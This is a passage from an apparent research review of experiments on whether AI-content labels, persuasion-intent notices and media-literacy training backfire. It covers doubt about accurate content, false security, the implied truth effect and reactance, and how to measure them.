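Participants in the British experiment were seeing the intent disclosure for the first time, and it seems to have encouraged them to engage. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 versus 3.0) and spent longer in the conversation. Regular users who see the notice often might click past it.

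The disclosure could lose most of its effect. Suppose, as before, that it helped only the people who remembered it, by about 8.6 points each. If only one in five regular users still noticed and remembered it, the average reduction would fall from 6.8 points to about 1.7, which is about as small as the effect of the faded training in the table.

Researchers could measure habituation by having people use a chatbot every day for a month and testing how much it persuades them in the first and last weeks. One group would see the notice in every conversation, and another only when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If the second group still resisted at the end and the first did not, this would support reserving such notices for persuasive chatbots.

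A notice could also act as a booster for earlier training. In the video experiment, a reminder of the danger alone added almost nothing, which suggests that such a notice should briefly explain the tactic, for example that the chatbot may leave out facts that support the other side.

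## Evidence that warnings and training can backfire

A warning or lesson backfires when it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. In the British experiment, people who saw the identity label moved half a point further towards the chatbot's position than people who saw no notice. Chance could easily explain that gap, so this was a null result rather than a backfire. The lesson for Estonian pupils did backfire on one outcome, because it led them to reject more of ChatGPT's correct solutions.

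The lesson may also have helped those pupils catch a few more wrong solutions, so anyone who says an intervention backfired has to name the outcome that got worse. Researchers who measure a dozen outcomes may find one that looks worse by chance.

### Doubt about accurate content

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in 2026, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people to rate eight posts giving advice on food safety and disease prevention. The posts were in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all eight, basing four on articles that debunked health rumours and four on the rumours themselves. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

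The notice lowered credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. People rated accurate posts about 0.8 points higher than false ones without the notice, but rated the two almost the same with it.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which helps false posts that sound factual, but also as cold and lacking expertise, which hurts the explanations in accurate posts. They did not test this explanation, and it is slightly awkward because readers would have to apply the first stereotype mainly to false posts and the second mainly to accurate ones.

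The study used only four false posts, so the result could depend on quirks in their wording. The notice raised the credibility of the false food posts by about 1.05 points, which implies a rise of only about 0.37 for the false posts on disease. Lin and Zhang found no significant differences between individual posts, but they accept that eight posts are too few for a sensitive check. They also knew of no earlier study with the same pattern.

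The most similar experiment reproduced only half of that result. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post made a true or false claim and came with either a photograph or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels. Two groups saw "AI-Generated" labels, and in one of these groups a third of the images had wrong or missing labels. The table combines the two groups with labels. Its figures are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients in the study's statistical model.

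| Post | How labels changed the odds of judging the claim correctly |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Up by about a quarter |
| AI image, true claim | Down by about a fifth |
| Photograph, false claim | Down by about a seventh |
| Photograph, true claim | No clear change |

Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, whereas Lin and Zhang found the opposite with text. The experiments were also run in different countries, so each result could be right for its own setting. But in both, labels made people doubt accurate content.

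Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. People who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (a d-prime of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without labels), a difference that was only just statistically significant. This is partly because the study paired AI images with true claims as often as with false ones, so relying on the label could not help. The researchers had to write many of the true captions themselves because they could not find enough real examples. If most realistic AI images in people's feeds illustrate false claims, distrusting labeled claims would help them more often than it misled them.

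Larger studies also found that AI labels can reduce belief in accurate content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. A line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The drop was smaller among people who had first read about how AI produces news.

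#### Labels about origin and labels about truth

Different wording might avoid some of this problem. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, by Wittenberg and colleagues, compared several labels on posts with AI-generated images. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, labeling an image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34. People said even the plain AI label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it described only how the image was made.

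Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the results cannot show how the labels would affect belief in true posts. They suggest that a platform could protect users better by labelling misleading images as misleading than by labelling all AI images as AI. Harmless images would then go unlabelled, but someone would first have to identify the misleading ones.

### Sound advice that persuades less

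A warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is right, as the partisan warnings did when GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions. The most direct test of telling people that an accurate AI intends to persuade them found a smaller loss. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a model argued against conspiracy theories that Americans had said they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in ordinary conversations and by 9.1 points among people who had read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.

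After adjustment for starting beliefs, the warning reduced the correction by an estimated 1.8 points, or about a sixth. Because only 132 people saw the warning, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 2.5. The researchers calculated that the AI very probably kept at least half of its effect (a probability of 97 per cent or more) but could easily have lost a quarter.

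Presenting the conversation as a debate did not detectably weaken the correction either. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did weaken it, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A warning may do little to undermine good advice when the chatbot has specific evidence against a specific claim, but the British chatbot also relied on facts, and a fuller disclosure halved its effect.

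Lower trust in AI may also weaken corrections. Across three experiments, corrections were about 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If trust caused the difference, a warning that lowered trust by one point would shrink the correction by about 2 points. The warnings described earlier had much smaller effects on trust, and people with low trust still changed their minds by more than 10 points.

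People may also learn less from a message when they know that AI generated it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that a message was AI-generated found it less credible and retained 17 per cent less of the information. If the information was sound, disclosure clearly backfired, and a survey of attitudes alone would not have detected the lower retention.

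#### When the loss outweighs the protection

These losses matter more the more often the AI is right. Suppose each conversation would move an unwarned person 10 points, and a warning cuts that movement by half when the AI is wrong and by a quarter when it is right. The warning then prevents 5 points of harmful movement in each conversation where the AI is wrong and 2.5 points of useful movement in each one where it is right. If every point counts equally, the warning does more good than harm only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of conversations.

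Disclosing that a dishonest campaign's chatbot is trying to persuade could easily pass this test. A general warning above every answer to a health question probably would not if most of the answers are accurate. But believing one false claim about cancer treatment could do more harm than doubting several true ones about sleep, so the points may not count equally.

### False security

People who have taken a course or seen a label might feel safer than they are and check claims less. Many researchers raise this possibility, but few have tested it.

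Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled photographs. Labels had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their judgements, including their judgements of these claims. The researchers also see a serious risk that users will overestimate how much labels protect them, a prediction based partly on the 76 per cent of people with labels who said they would like to see them on real platforms.

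In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. They tested a disclaimer about relying on the model, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the answer implicit. All three reduced over-reliance, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of false security around AI advice, but it does not show that the disclaimer caused the extra confidence.

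Other claims, such as BCG's claim about its overconfident consultants, are conjecture. Lin and Zhang describe a "heuristic trust trap", in which a label makes people assume that AI content is objective and so check it less, but they did not measure how much people checked. The direct measurements of training give little support to the idea that it makes people overconfident, since neither LLMimic nor the lessons on voice assistants clearly raised people's confidence that they could resist persuasion.

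To test properly whether training gives people false security, researchers would ask trained and untrained people how well they expect to resist a chatbot's persuasion, then let them talk with one and check its claims if they wish. Training would have given false security if the trained group expected to resist better but checked less and changed their views as much as the untrained group.

### What people infer from a missing label

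When some content carries a warning label, people may find unlabelled content more believable. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in their 2020 research on fact-checking. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that warnings in the first Pennycook experiment lowered belief in labelled headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.011. The effect disappeared when Pennycook's team also marked some headlines as verified.

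Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or altered images. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on the same scale for the labelled images and raised it by 0.019 for unlabelled images.

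That rise is not necessarily harmful, because many of the unlabelled images were real photographs, and trusting those more is an improvement. The labels raised the perceived authenticity of real photographs by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and of unlabelled AI images by 0.011, which was not. The experiment was too small to show whether the two effects differ.

If the 0.011 figure is right, about eight unlabelled AI images would cancel the benefit of one labelled image. A platform that labelled fewer than about one in nine of its AI images could therefore leave its users more deceived overall. This assumes the effect on unlabelled images stays the same when labels are rare. The effect would probably shrink, because users would see few labels to draw conclusions from.

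Other experiments give mixed evidence. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall effect, apparently because two effects cancelled out. Labelled images led people to infer that unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made them more sceptical in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi, who tested AI labels on news headlines, found no such spillover.

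Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the clearest harm with photographs, since an AI label can never flag a real photograph with a false caption. A chatbot that persuades without disclosing its intent could benefit in the same way from the disclosures on other chatbots, but none of these experiments tested that. Researchers could test it by having people talk with a chatbot that discloses its intent and then with one that has the same intent but doesn't disclose it.

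### Resentment of the warning

Reactance could lead some people to believe content more when it is labelled. If this were common, blunter labels should work worse, but "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-Generated" in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, "Misleading" and "AI-generated" had almost identical effects.

Wittenberg and colleagues also cite research in which fact-check labels generally reduced belief in the labeled claims, even among people inclined to dismiss such labels as biased. An average could still hide resentment in a small minority. In the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran before their experiment, some of the 18 participants suspected that platforms would apply labels selectively. This shows distrust of the platforms, but it is not evidence that a label would make these participants believe a false claim.

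A warning can also increase persuasion even when no one resents it. For example, readers have taken a sponsorship notice as a sign of expertise, and advisers have exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Making the warning sound less bossy would not solve either problem.

### The record of backfire effects

Past warnings about backfire have been too strong. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made conservatives believe more firmly that the weapons had existed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire, even though they chose issues where it seemed likely.

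Later work on corrections is consistent with this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand summarise meta-analyses in which the effect of corrections often shrinks or vanishes among committed believers, but does not reverse. In their own experiments, belief fell even among people who were most certain of their conspiracy theory. Among those who called the theory very important to their worldview, belief fell by about 8 points on average when the AI used evidence.

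This record is a good reason to doubt that people will defiantly believe whatever a label warns them about. It is less reassuring about whether warnings make people doubt accurate content. Prebunking researchers still dispute whether their games make people too suspicious of real news, and several separate experiments have found that AI labels lower belief in true claims. These losses are mostly small, but they have appeared too often to dismiss as chance.

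These backfire effects do not seem to lead to a general loss of trust. The label in Wang and colleagues' experiment reduced interest in basic income but did not significantly change support for it or concern about misinformation online. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, though DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings reduced it slightly.

People can distrust news images even without an AI label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. People who thought an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to be interested in the outlet's newsletter, even when they were wrong about the image. Labelling the AI image slightly reduced the damage to the outlet.

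Leaving out an AI label also carries a risk if people later learn that AI was used. In the experiment on public health messages, readers who weren't told about the AI did not suspect it. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source, whereas telling them at the start preserved the institution's credibility. An experiment that compares labelled and unlabelled messages, but ends before readers learn that the unlabelled ones used AI, will therefore make labels look worse than they are.
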